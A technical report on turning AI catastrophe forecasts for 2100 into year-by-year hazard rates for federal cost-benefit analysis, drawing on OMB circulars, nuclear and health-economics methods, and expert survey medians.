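# Converting long-horizon AI catastrophe forecasts into annual hazard rates for regulatory analysis

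## Why a forecast for 2100 does not fit a twenty-year rule analysis

Surveys about the risk from artificial intelligence usually ask for the chance of a catastrophe by some distant date, often 2100. An expert might answer 10%. A federal agency that wants to regulate advanced AI has to estimate what its rule would achieve in each year of an analysis period, commonly about twenty years, so it needs a separate risk estimate for each year from 2027 to 2046. The survey answer covers all 74 years from 2027 through 2100, and an analyst cannot tell from it how much of the 10% falls in the first twenty years or in any one of them.

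Statisticians call the 10% a cumulative probability, which is the chance that an event happens at least once by a stated date. The agency needs something closer to a hazard rate, which is the current rate per year at which the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. The conversion is simple arithmetic, but it requires an assumption about how the risk is spread across the century, and a respondent who gave one number for 2100 did not specify that. Here, "catastrophe" means the death of more than 10% of people within five years.

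### What the agency has to produce

A regulatory impact analysis sets out the expected benefits and costs of a rule before an agency issues it. Executive Order 12866, which President Clinton signed in 1993, requires one for the largest rules, mainly those that would affect the economy by $100 million or more in any one year. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews the analysis. OIRA's 2011 answers to agencies' frequent questions, titled *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, state that benefits alone can meet this threshold, so a cheap rule that averts a large expected loss still needs a full analysis. The later steps, listed in an OMB primer also titled *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, are to identify the consequences of each alternative, quantify them and put dollar values on them, discount the future ones, evaluate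 those that can't be given a dollar value, and characterize the uncertainty.

OMB's detailed instructions for regulatory analysis are in Circular A-4, and the version in force has changed twice in recent years. OMB issued the original in September 2003 and a long revision in November 2023, which applied to proposed rules from March 2024. In January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14192, which directs OMB in Section 6(b) to revoke the 2023 circular and reinstate the 2003 one (Federal Register 2025). OMB did so in February 2025, according to the journal article *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*.

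Nothing appears to have replaced the 2003 text since. The White House list of OMB memoranda shows no successor among those issued between 3 February and 24 June 2026. In November 2026, *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (Speck 2026) relayed an argument by Greg Leiserson and Kathleen Bryant of the Tax Law Center for exempting tax and transfer rules from OIRA's cost-benefit requirement, which suggests that the requirement still applied.

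Under the 2003 circular, an agency first presents its benefits and costs year by year, undiscounted, then converts them to present values at two real (inflation-adjusted) rates. The 7% rate estimates the average pre-tax return on private capital and suits rules that mainly displace investment. The 3% rate approximates how savers discount future consumption, based on the historical return on long-term government debt, and suits rules that mainly affect what people consume. At a rate r, a dollar of benefit t years ahead is worth 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today. A dollar of benefit twenty years ahead is therefore worth 55 cents today at 3% and 26 cents at 7%. A dollar of benefit in 2100, 74 years ahead, is worth 11 cents at 3% and less than one cent at 7%. A rule against mass death would surely have important effects on later generations, and for such rules OIRA recommended considering a further calculation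 at a lower but still positive rate.

Circular A-94 covers the analysis of federal programs and is the source of the 7% default. Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, restored its 1992 text as OMB's director. Vought (2026), in *2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94*, told agencies that the rates in the circular's Appendix C do not apply to regulatory analysis, so they are the wrong choice for a rule even though OMB updates them every year.

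### The baseline, and what respondents had in mind

A rule's benefit is the difference between the future with the rule and the future without it. The future without it is the baseline, which the 2003 circular defines as the best assessment of how the world would look absent the proposed action. OIRA told agencies to build in their best forecast of how that world will change, including "technological changes and advances". An agency that assigns AI the same yearly risk in 2045 as in 2027 is therefore making a forecast about technology, and it should be able to defend that forecast. OMB was more explicit when it proposed the 2023 revision. It gave the example of a harm that will grow more severe over time and wanted the baseline to show the growth, as the GW Regulatory Studies Center (2023) noted in comparing the proposal with the older text. OMB dropped that wording when it revoked the revision,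 but the 2003 circular still lists "changes in external factors affecting expected benefits and costs" among the things a baseline may have to reflect.

A survey answer and a baseline can also assume different policies, a problem that better dates would not fix. Someone who says 10% by 2100 has presumably allowed for government responses, perhaps including the rule under analysis, which the baseline excludes. If respondents expected that rule to be adopted and to work, their 10% is too low as an estimate of the risk without it. The size of the error is hard to estimate because surveys rarely ask respondents which laws they assumed. An agency can use more than one baseline, provided it measures benefits and costs against the same one in each analysis. The circular recommends considering this when several baselines are reasonable and the choice significantly affects the estimates.

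For rules above $1 billion a year, the circular requires a formal quantitative analysis of uncertainty. John Graham, introducing the circular as OIRA's administrator in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*, listed this requirement among the significant changes and warned that OMB may return a rule whose analysis does not conform. Agencies should in general also include a sensitivity analysis, which reruns the results under other plausible assumptions. The timing of a catastrophe is one such assumption. An agency that turned a 2100 forecast into yearly risks using only one hazard curve (one path of the hazard rate over the years) would have a hard time arguing that it had done either analysis properly.

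### Twenty years is a habit

The 2003 circular does not fix the length of the analysis period. Agencies should start their estimates in the year the final rule begins to have effects and extend them far enough to cover all important benefits and costs. OMB kept this principle in 2023 and strengthened it. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (2023), an earlier paper with the same title as the journal article, OMB explicitly told agencies in the revised text not to stop before that point.

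The figure of about twenty years comes from OIRA's 2011 answers. OIRA wrote that an analysis would ideally include all future costs and benefits, but that under a "rule of reason" the agency should consider how far ahead it can reasonably predict and limit the analysis to that period. For rules that need large up-front investments, the agency can instead use the life of the capital. OIRA added that most agencies use a standard period of 10 to 20 years and rarely go beyond 50. These figures describe practice, and the document opens with a notice that it does not alter existing requirements.

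Agencies use different analysis periods for different rules. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in its 2024 proposal to make companies report cyber incidents, counted costs over eleven years, from 2023 to 2033. The Food and Drug Administration used twenty years for its 2024 rule on laboratory-developed medical tests, which a federal court later struck down for unrelated reasons. For appliance efficiency standards, the Department of Energy customarily counts the effects of products sold over thirty years until those products wear out. The Environmental Protection Agency analyzed its 2024 limits on PFAS chemicals in drinking water over 82 years, to 2105. An agency could therefore in principle extend its analysis of an AI rule to 2100, the survey's end date. But it would have to claim that it can reasonably predict the rule's effects in the 2090s. It would also still need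 a risk for each year, because discounting gives a catastrophe in 2030 much more weight than one in 2090.

Executive Order 14192 adds a complication because its regulatory budget uses a different time horizon. OIRA's *Accounting Methods under Executive Order 14192* notes that rules' own analyses often cover different periods, so for the budget it has agencies treat costs as lasting forever and discount them at 7%, unless they can give a specific and credible reason for another horizon. A permanent cost of $200 million a year then has a present value of $2.9 billion. The budget covers only costs and cost savings and does not replace the benefit-cost analysis under Executive Order 12866, for which OIRA confirms that Circular A-4 still requires discount rates of both 3% and 7%. But one AI rule could easily have a benefit table that ends in 2046 and a budget entry that never ends, so the two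 figures would not be directly comparable.

### From yearly risk to a dollar figure

The yearly risk enters the analysis at the start of a chain of multiplications. For each year of the window the analyst takes the chance that the catastrophe happens in that year under the baseline, multiplies it by the share of that chance which the rule removes, and multiplies again by the harm in dollars. The product is that year's expected benefit. Discounting each year's benefit to the present and adding up the results gives the number that goes into the summary table. With p(t) for the chance in year t, s(t) for the share removed, L for the harm and r for the discount rate:

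present value = sum over t = 2027 to 2046 of p(t) × s(t) × L ÷ (1 + r)^(t − 2026)

Suppose the harm is $10 trillion, far below what agencies' usual dollar values for preventing a death would imply for tens of millions of Americans, and the rule removes a tenth of the risk in every year. If the analyst spreads the 10 percentage points evenly over the 74 years, each year gets about 0.135 of a point. The expected benefit is 0.00135 × 0.1 × $10 trillion, or about $1.35 billion a year. Over the twenty years, its present value is $20.1 billion at 3% and $14.3 billion at 7%. The annual benefit exceeds the billion-dollar threshold even though the rule is weak and the harm is undervalued, so OMB would probably require the formal uncertainty analysis for a serious AI safety rule.

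The estimated benefit is proportional to the yearly risk, p(t), so doubling p(t) in every year doubles the benefit. The same is true of the share of risk removed and the harm, which are also very uncertain, but an agency has to choose those values openly. It can make an assumption about timing without noticing if it divides a 10% forecast for 2100 by 74 years, which treats the risk as equal in every year.

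### What "10% by 2100" leaves open

A forecaster may give an agency a 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2100 without saying how that risk is spread over the years. The chance of a catastrophe by the end of 2046, when the rule's analysis window closes, could then be anywhere from 0%, if all the risk falls after 2046, to 10%, if all of it falls in or before that year. It cannot be higher than 10%, because any catastrophe that happens by the end of 2046 also happens by the end of 2100.

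Two experts can reasonably give the same 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100 but disagree about how much of that risk falls within the twenty-year window. One may think that AI capable of killing on this scale will not exist before the 2050s, which puts all of the risk after the window. The other may expect such AI by 2030 and think that the danger is concentrated in the first decade after it arrives, which puts nearly all of the risk inside the window. A survey that asks only about the risk by 2100 would not show this difference.

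For the rule with the $10 trillion harm, the first expert's dates give a benefit of zero. The largest benefit consistent with the forecast is about $93 billion at a 7% discount rate, if all ten dates fall in 2027. Even if all ten fall within the twenty-year window, the benefit depends on when. If they all fall in 2046, the benefit at 7% is only $26 billion, less than a third of the 2027 figure. The gap is smaller at 3%, with $55 billion for 2046 and $97 billion for 2027.

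Every conversion therefore adds an assumption about timing that the forecast does not contain. The even spread, which puts just under three of the ten dates in the window, assumes that the late 2020s are about as dangerous as the 2090s. It looks neutral mainly because it is the first method anyone would try. Other methods add information, such as a date for the arrival of advanced AI or a trend in computing power, and they can improve on the even spread only if that information is good.

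Forecasts for earlier dates from the same people also help. If those who said 10% by 2100 also say 4% by 2040, the risk by 2046, the end of the window, must lie between 4% and 10%. A forecast for 2046 would give that risk directly. This works only when each forecast concerns the same event. Forecasts that define catastrophe differently, such as human extinction in one and the death of a tenth of humanity in another, cannot be combined into one curve.

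## Hazard rates, and spreading a forecast evenly over the years

The $20.1 billion benefit of the example rule came from dividing a 10% forecast by 74 years. This shortcut is nearly right for a 10% forecast but far off for a 50% one. To see why, an analyst has to distinguish four quantities.

The survival probability, S(t), is the chance that the catastrophe has not happened by time t. It starts at 1 and never rises. The hazard rate, λ(t), applies only while the catastrophe has not happened. Actuaries call it the force of mortality, and engineers call it the failure rate. Adding up the hazard rate over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, which can exceed 1 and so is not a probability. A regulatory analysis multiplies dollars by the chance, seen from today, that the catastrophe happens in a particular year. That chance equals the survival probability at the start of the year minus the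 survival probability at the end.

The differences are easiest to see with a hazard rate far higher than any in the AI examples, here 0.20 a year:

| Year | Hazard rate | Cumulative hazard at year's end | Survival probability at year's end | Chance of the event in that year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 81.9% | 18.1% |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 67.0% | 14.8% |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 54.9% | 12.2% |
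| 4 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 44.9% | 9.9% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 36.8% | 8.1% |

The hazard rate stays the same, but the chance that the event first happens in a given year falls from 18.1% in year 1 to 8.1% in year 5, because there is a 55% chance that it has already happened by the start of year 5. A cumulative hazard of 1.00 corresponds to a cumulative probability of 63%.

The link between the two follows from the definition of the hazard rate. Over a short interval dt, the survival probability falls by the hazard rate times the interval times whatever survival probability is left:

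dS = −λ(t) × S(t) × dt

Dividing both sides by S(t) turns the left side into the change in ln S. Adding up the changes from the start, where S = 1 and ln S = 0, gives ln S = −H, so S = e^(−H). The cumulative probability P is one minus the survival probability:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

When H is small, P and H are almost equal, which is why the shortcut works for small forecasts.

### The constant-hazard conversion

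The simplest hazard curve has the same rate in every year. Over T years the cumulative hazard is then λT, so P = 1 − e^(−λT), and solving for the rate gives:

λ = −ln(1 − P) ÷ T

For 10% over 74 years, −ln(0.9) is 0.1054, and dividing by 74 gives a hazard rate of 0.142% a year. Twenty years at that rate make a cumulative hazard of 0.0285, or a 2.8% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2046. Plain division gives 2.7%. The gap widens quickly for larger forecasts:

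| Forecast for 2100 | Constant hazard, per year | Forecast ÷ 74, per year | Chance by end of 2046, constant hazard | Chance by end of 2046, plain division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.142% | 0.135% | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| 50% | 0.937% | 0.676% | 17.1% | 13.5% |
| 90% | 3.11% | 1.22% | 46.3% | 24.3% |

Plain division gives every year the same number of percentage points. That forecast is coherent, but its hazard rate rises because each year's points are divided by a smaller survival probability. For the 50% forecast, the hazard rate rises from about 0.68% in 2027 to 1.33% in 2100. It is a mistake to divide the forecast by 74 and use the result as a constant hazard rate. A hazard rate of 0.676% a year for 74 years gives a cumulative probability of 39%, not the 50% the forecaster stated. For the 10% forecast, the same mistake gives 9.5%.

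For the example rule, switching from plain division to a constant hazard raises the present value from $20.1 billion to $20.9 billion at a 3% discount rate. With a 50% forecast, the same switch would raise it from $101 billion to $128 billion. An agency can ignore the first difference but not the second, and it has little reason to use plain division in either case, since the correct formula fits in one spreadsheet cell.

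### The same conversion in health economics

Health economists need this conversion whenever a trial reports deaths over several years and their model uses one-year steps. *Estimating Transition Probabilities from Published Evidence* (Gidwani and Russell, 2020) gives the usual formulas. The formula r = −ln(1 − p) ÷ t converts a probability p over a time t into a rate r, and p = 1 − e^(−rt) converts the rate back into a probability for a step of any length t.

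Gidwani and Russell's worked example is a study of 100 people with congestive heart failure, 40 of whom died within four years. The formula gives 0.128 deaths per person-year and a yearly probability of 12.0%, which leaves 60 survivors after four years. Applying 10% a year, a quarter of 40%, would leave about 66. Gidwani and Russell also count the person-years by hand, assuming that those who died lived two years on average, and get a rate of 0.125. The rates differ because "evenly" can mean spreading the deaths equally over the four years, as the hand count and plain division do, or keeping the death rate constant among those still alive, as the formula does.

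The formula works only when there are two possible outcomes. Gidwani and Russell show this with 124 patients who were good candidates for a heart transplant. After three years, 92 had received one, 23 had died and 9 were still waiting. An analyst who converts the deaths and the transplants separately with the two-outcome formula, then runs the model forward, gets about 16 deaths and 23 people still waiting. The formula underestimates the death rate because most patients left the waiting list early and spent little time at risk of dying on it. If both rates were constant, patients on the list died at a rate of about 0.17 a year, compared with the formula's 0.07.

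A forecast about AI has the same problem if something other than a catastrophe can end the danger. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2100, a 50% chance that someone makes advanced AI permanently safe first, and a 40% chance that the danger is still there in 2100. With constant rates for both outcomes, the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2046 is 3.7%, compared with 2.8% from the simple formula. The algebra gets harder with more outcomes. For models with four or more states, *A Procedure for Deriving Formulas to Convert Transition Rates to Probabilities* (Jones, Epstein and García-Mochón, 2017) describes a way to break the long formulas into steps that fit in a spreadsheet.

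Health economists also drop the constant rate when they have data on timing. *In situ breast cancer surgeries in Sweden*, a cost-effectiveness model covering thirty years, uses a yearly chance of local or regional recurrence after mastectomy of 5.5% for the first five years, 2.6% for the next five and 0.7% after that. Leaving aside deaths from other causes, these rates imply a 43% chance of recurrence over thirty years. An analyst who knew only the 43% and assumed a constant hazard would put the chance of recurrence in the first five years at 9%, while the model's rates put it at 25%.

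The direction of the conversion also matters. *Progressive health states and transition probabilities in pediatric dental caries* (Teplitzky, Schwendicke and colleagues, 2026) used the constant-hazard formula to put studies of tooth decay on a common time step. It used the longest step that any study reported, partly because repeatedly extrapolating from short steps can inflate short-term fluctuations. An agency with a forecast for 2100 has to convert one long period into many short ones, so the way the risk is spread over the years comes entirely from the formula.

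### How nuclear regulators value an averted accident

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has a standard way to value accidents that a new requirement would prevent. For damage to property outside the plant, NRC's *Regulatory Analysis Guidelines of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* give a calculation that amounts to:

value = N × ΔF × B × C, where C = (e^(−r × ti) − e^(−r × tf)) ÷ r

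Here N is the number of plants, ΔF the reduction in accidents per plant per year, B the damage from one accident and r the discount rate. The plant starts operating in ti years (zero if already running) and reaches the end of its life in tf years. C is today's value of one dollar a year over the plant's operating life. The staff's latest revision of the guidelines was awaiting the Commission's approval in August 2024, according to NRC's *Adding It All Up*, but the discount factor is the same as in NRC's 1997 handbook.

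NEI (2005), the Nuclear Energy Institute's industry guidance on license renewals, works through a similar calculation for radiation exposure. The expected public dose from accidents is 9 person-rem a year (a person-rem is a unit of collective radiation dose). At $2,000 per person-rem, the expected loss is $18,000 a year. Over a twenty-year renewal at a 7% discount rate, C is 10.76 years and the present value is $193,680. NEI also asks for the calculation at 3%, which raises the present value to about $271,000.

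The yearly loss in these calculations is the same throughout the plant's life. NRC notes that it reflects the accident risk in "a representative year", which makes the method a constant-hazard model. An agency could apply it to the example AI rule. A tenth of 0.142% a year times $10 trillion is $1.42 billion a year. Multiplying that by 10.76 gives $15.3 billion, slightly more than the $14.9 billion from discounting each of the twenty years separately at 7% and adding up the results.

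Part of that gap comes from continuous discounting, and part from NRC's formula omitting the survival probability. The omission is harmless for reactors because core damage frequencies are so low. NRC generally wants some other justification for a requirement that would cut core damage frequency by less than 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year, and at frequencies anywhere near that level the survival probability stays very close to 1 over twenty years. The omission overstates the benefit by about 1% with a 10% AI forecast and by about 7% with a 50% forecast. Adding the hazard rate to the discount rate wherever r appears in C corrects the error.

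### Whether AI fits the premises

Using a constant hazard rate means assuming that the risk is the same every year, regardless of what has happened before or how the technology changes. This is a reasonable approximation for a mature fleet of nuclear reactors, but not for AI.

A constant hazard has no memory, so years already survived make no difference. Under the 10% forecast, the chance of catastrophe over the next twenty years would be 2.8% in both 2027 and 2080, whatever had happened in between. This is a fair approximation for reactors. Operators replace worn parts, and engineers estimate accident frequency from combinations of component failures, using failure rates largely from existing reliability data. One more quiet year at one plant therefore adds little information, though a major accident matters more, as Three Mile Island did in 1979. Quiet years would be much more informative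 for advanced AI, because nobody knows whether the hazard is large or negligible. Every year in which people use such systems without disaster is some evidence that it is small. A near miss would be evidence of the opposite, though it might also prompt precautions that lower the hazard afterwards.

A constant hazard rate is plausible for a nuclear plant whose license fixes its design and power output. Nuclear analysts can also adjust for factors that do change. NEI has them estimate the surrounding population for a year in the second half of the renewal period, because the population is usually larger by then, which makes the estimate more cautious. An agency could likewise use the AI hazard in a late year as its representative value, but it would first need to estimate the trend. The capability of AI systems, the number in use and the quality of safety methods will all change before 2100.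 Some of these changes raise the hazard and others lower it, and there is no obvious reason to expect them to cancel out every year.

Even an analyst with good data can be wrong about the later years. Gidwani and Russell mention an analysis of artificial hips that extrapolated from eight years of follow-up. Sixteen years of data later showed that the analysis had picked the wrong hip as the most successful and cost-effective. Analysts of AI catastrophes have no comparable record to extrapolate from.

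The assumption about technology is the hardest to defend. NRC's formula counts risk only from the date the plant starts operating. If a plant has twenty years left but will not run for the first ten, C at 7% falls from 10.76 to 3.57. NEI also tells plant owners to give the date at which they froze their risk model and to discuss any later changes to the plant, such as an increase in power. The even spread for AI has no equivalent of either step. It starts on 1 January 2027 whether or not any existing system could kill a tenth of humanity. If the world switched off every AI system for ten years, the formula would still add 1.4 percentage points of risk over that period.

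### The case for using it anyway

The constant hazard has one parameter, and anyone who knows the forecast and its end date can reproduce it in a minute. This helps in a rulemaking, where companies, advocates and OIRA's reviewers will all check the numbers. Using it also prevents the agency, once it has chosen a forecast, from picking a curve that makes the rule pass or fail. The agency can also cite NRC's long use of a constant yearly frequency. Anyone who prefers another curve can show how much the benefits differ from this reference case and explain why. These are good reasons to include the constant hazard in an analysis, but they are not evidence that the hazard is constant.

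The 2.8% depends little on forecasters' beliefs about timing, which is easy to miss. The 20-year window covers 27% of the 74 years, and the conversion puts 28% of a 10% forecast's risk in it. Forecasters who expect the danger early and those who expect it late both get 2.8%, though the probability for those 20 years could be anywhere from 0% to 10% depending on timing.

An ordinary sensitivity analysis does not test whether the risk comes early or late. In its 1997 handbook, the NRC let analysts use expert judgment to estimate changes in accident frequency, but warned that direct estimates can be inaccurate. It suggested an error factor of at least five for sensitivity tests on power reactors. Applying a factor of five to the AI hazard gives a range from 0.03% to 0.71% a year, but this moves the hazard in every year up or down together.

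The result also depends on the date in the survey question. If the survey had asked about 2200 instead, a respondent who expects all of the danger before 2100 would still answer 10%, but the forecast period would be 174 years. With a constant hazard, the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2046 would then be 1.2%. The estimated benefit of the rule would fall by more than half, although the respondent's view of the risk had not changed.

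## Forecasts for several dates and the hazards they imply

Under a constant hazard, any forecast of 10% by 2100 implies a 2.8% risk for 2027 to 2046, whatever the forecaster believes about timing. If the forecaster also gives probabilities for 2030 and 2050, the analyst can calculate a separate constant rate for each period between the dates, which produces a piecewise-constant hazard.

At a steady hazard rate λ, the survival probability shrinks over an interval by a factor of e^(−λ × years). With S_start for the survival probability at the beginning of the interval and S_end for the one at its close, solving for the rate gives:

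λ = ln(S_start ÷ S_end) ÷ years

Suppose a forecaster says 1% by the end of 2030, 5% by the end of 2050 and 10% by the end of 2100. The survival probabilities are 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, and the intervals last four, twenty and fifty years:

- 2027 to 2030: ln(1 ÷ 0.99) ÷ 4 = 0.251% a year
- 2031 to 2050: ln(0.99 ÷ 0.95) ÷ 20 = 0.206% a year
- 2051 to 2100: ln(0.95 ÷ 0.90) ÷ 50 = 0.108% a year

The window covers four years at the first rate and sixteen at the second, which gives a cumulative hazard of 0.0430, or a 4.2% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2046. The constant hazard gave 2.8%, a third lower, because it does not reflect the forecaster's view that half of the century's risk comes before 2051.

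### What experts said in 2026

Those three numbers are actual survey answers from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a recurring survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. According to the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel then had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. It also had 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting tournaments, and 1,400 members of the public.

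The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), it used the same definition of catastrophe as this report and covered catastrophes that AI directly causes. Forecasters answered under two scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. AI is a capable assistant to human workers in the slow scenario, and can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks in the rapid one.

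An agency would more naturally start from a forecast that assumes neither scenario, since its baseline has to cover whatever AI progress actually happens. The panel's unconditional medians appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) and in the institute's report on the wave. The table converts all three sets of expert medians:

| Median expert, Wave 9 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2027–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 | Chance by end of 2046 | Same, constant hazard from the 2100 answer |
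|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | 0.020% | 0.046% | 0.020% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Unconditional | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 0.075% | 0.086% | 0.062% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% | 0.251% | 0.206% | 0.108% | 4.2% | 2.8% |

In every row, using the forecasts for all three dates gives a higher risk in the window than assuming a constant hazard. The gap is smallest for the unconditional forecast, whose hazard rate changes little over the century. An agency that had only the 5% forecast for 2100 and assumed a constant hazard would underestimate the risk in the window by about a fifth.

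The institute says risk is roughly five times as high in the rapid-progress scenario, which is right for the cumulative probabilities in 2050 and 2100. The hazard rate, however, is more than twelve times as high up to 2030 and four to five times as high after that. The larger early increase matters for a rule with a twenty-year window because the early years are also discounted the least.

The slight decline in the rapid-progress hazard, from 0.251% to 0.206%, is too sensitive to small changes in the inputs to rely on. If the median expert had said 0.8% for 2030 instead of 1%, the first two rates would be 0.20% and 0.22%, so the hazard would rise. The experts answered in the middle of 2026, so the first interval lasts about four and a half years, and counting from then lowers the first rate to 0.22%. The event is also hard to assign to a single year. Its deaths build up over five years, so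 an analyst has to decide whether the catastrophe belongs to the year when they begin or the year when the toll passes 10%. The drop after 2050 is more reliable, since no plausible rounding of the 5% and 10% forecasts would remove it.

The unconditional row is a better baseline than an average of the slow and rapid curves weighted by the panel's scenario forecasts. In an earlier wave, the average expert gave 23% to rapid progress and 28% to slow, but these figures are forecasts of a vote, not probabilities of the scenarios. The question asked what share of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that a scenario best matched reality. An expert who expects 30% of the panel to choose the slow scenario answers 30%, whether they are nearly certain of that share or think it only slightly more likely than not. Readers pointed this out in comments on *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute changed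 its wording. The weighted average would also leave out the middle scenario, which has no curve in the published catastrophe medians. The two scenario rows can serve as a sensitivity analysis.

Forecasts in the same wave partly reflect expectations about policy. The median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Some forecasters also wrote that they expected warning events to lead to protective mandates before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. Even the unconditional figures therefore probably understate somewhat the risk in a baseline without the rule.

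An agency also has to choose the right survey question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked separately about a catastrophe from any cause, and the unconditional median forecasts were 4.2% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Those forecasts include pandemics and nuclear war, which an AI rule would mostly not affect. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30% in the slow one.

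### What the dates settle without any curve

The 4.2% figure still depends on the assumption that the hazard rate is constant from 2031 to 2050. Without it, the three answers show only that the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2046 is between the 1% stated for 2030 and the 5% stated for 2050. With the 2100 answer alone, the range was 0% to 10%.

The same reasoning gives a range of 0.3% to 2% for the unconditional forecast and 0.08% to 1% for the slow-progress forecast. These ranges are wide in relative terms, mostly because 2030 is so early in the window. A forecast for 2040 would narrow them considerably.

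Assuming only that the rapid-progress hazard never rises over the century also narrows the bounds on the window risk. The sixteen years from 2031 to 2046 must then hold at least their proportional share of the cumulative hazard for 2031 to 2050, which puts the window risk at 4.2% or more. The annual hazard from 2047 to 2050 must also be at least as high as the average after 2050, which caps the window risk at 4.6%. But an analyst who expects AI to grow more dangerous through the 2030s will reject this assumption, and the 1% forecast for 2030 is too fragile to settle the dispute.

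### The 2022 tournament

Forecasters made predictions for the same three dates in LEAP's predecessor, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June through October 2022. They worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and tried to persuade one another. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few changed their minds. Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, published the AI forecasts in detail, including the median answers of 30 AI experts and 88 superforecasters on a catastrophe of the same size.

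Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, so the first interval is the eight years from 2023 through 2030. Starting it in 2027 would assign eight years of forecast risk to four years and double the interval's annual hazard rate.

For questions beyond 2030 the organizers could not wait for the outcome, so they rewarded forecasters for predicting what other participants would say. Hadshar gives separate medians for the top fifth of each group on this measure:

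| 2022 tournament | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Hazard per year, 2023–2030 | 2031–2050 | 2051–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% | 0.044% | 0.239% | 0.153% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% | 0.001% | 0.036% | 0.028% |
| Top fifth of AI experts (5) | 0.03% | 0.5% | 3% | 0.004% | 0.024% | 0.051% |
| Top fifth of superforecasters (16) | 0.001% | 0.46% | 1.82% | 0.0001% | 0.023% | 0.028% |

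For both full groups, the implied hazard peaks between 2031 and 2050. The AI experts' rate in those years is more than five times their rate before 2031, and the superforecasters' rate is almost thirty times their earlier one. The teams' main disputes included whether sufficiently advanced AI would exist in time to do the damage, and doubts about this probably explain the low early rates. The decline after 2050 would make sense if forecasters expected people to have either made such systems safe by then or failed, but we can't tell from the medians whether they did.

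The top fifths do not share the mid-century peak, since their hazard is highest after 2050. These forecasters, who were the best at predicting other people's opinions, gave a smaller risk and placed a larger share of it beyond the end of a twenty-year window. One of these rows is based on only five experts, and nobody yet knows whether skill at predicting opinions goes with skill at predicting events decades ahead. Still, the rows are a reason not to assume that forecasters in general agreed on the mid-century peak.

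An agency could use the 2022 forecasts for the window by dropping the years that have passed. Applying the AI experts' first rate for four years and their second for sixteen gives 3.9%, and the same calculation with the superforecasters' rates gives 0.6%. The forecasts were made before the release of ChatGPT, so both figures are more a record of past opinion than evidence about the present. LEAP's unconditional forecast of 5% by 2100 is lower than the tournament's 12%, but it comes from a much broader panel, so the difference is not evidence that experts have become less worried.

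### Asking when

Wave 9 also included a question whose design better suits a rule analysis. Forecasters first gave the chance that a smaller event, one driven by AI that kills at least 50 people or does at least $100 billion of damage, would occur before the end of 2050. The median forecast was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Asked when the event would occur if it did, experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would occur by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2035.

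Multiplying the two parts gives a forecast for several dates. If the timing answers refer to an event that happens by 2050, a quarter of 62% is 15.5% by the end of 2031, and half is 31% by the end of 2035. The expert answers then convert as before:

| Interval | Chance by its end | Hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027–2031 | 15.5% | 3.4% |
| 2032–2035 | 31% | 5.1% |
| 2036–2050 | 62% | 4.0% |

The chance of at least one such event by the end of 2046 is 55%. A constant hazard fitted to the 62% alone also gives 55%, and would have put the one-in-four date in 2031 and the even-odds date in early 2036. The timing answers support the simple method in this case, but the analyst could not have known that without asking for them.

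Asking in two parts has several advantages for an agency. Both of the years that forecasters named, 2031 and 2035, lie well inside the window, but only the first of the dates 2030, 2050 and 2100 does. The agency can also replace the 62% with a lower figure and keep the timing, or test an earlier timing without changing the total. Most people probably find it easier to judge the year by which an event is as likely as not to have happened than to judge whether a risk by 2030 is 0.08% or 0.2%.

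One drawback is that people asked for years may give a different curve from people asked for probabilities. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that AI researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task within 17 years when asked for years, and within 34 years when asked for probabilities.

The harm-event rates cannot substitute for catastrophe rates, because an event that kills 50 people differs too much from one that kills hundreds of millions. They could support a separate line in the benefit table, but the arithmetic would differ because a harm event can happen more than once. If one occurrence does not change the hazard, the agency should multiply the damage per event by the expected number of events in the window, not by the 55% chance of at least one. That expected number equals the cumulative hazard,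 0.81.

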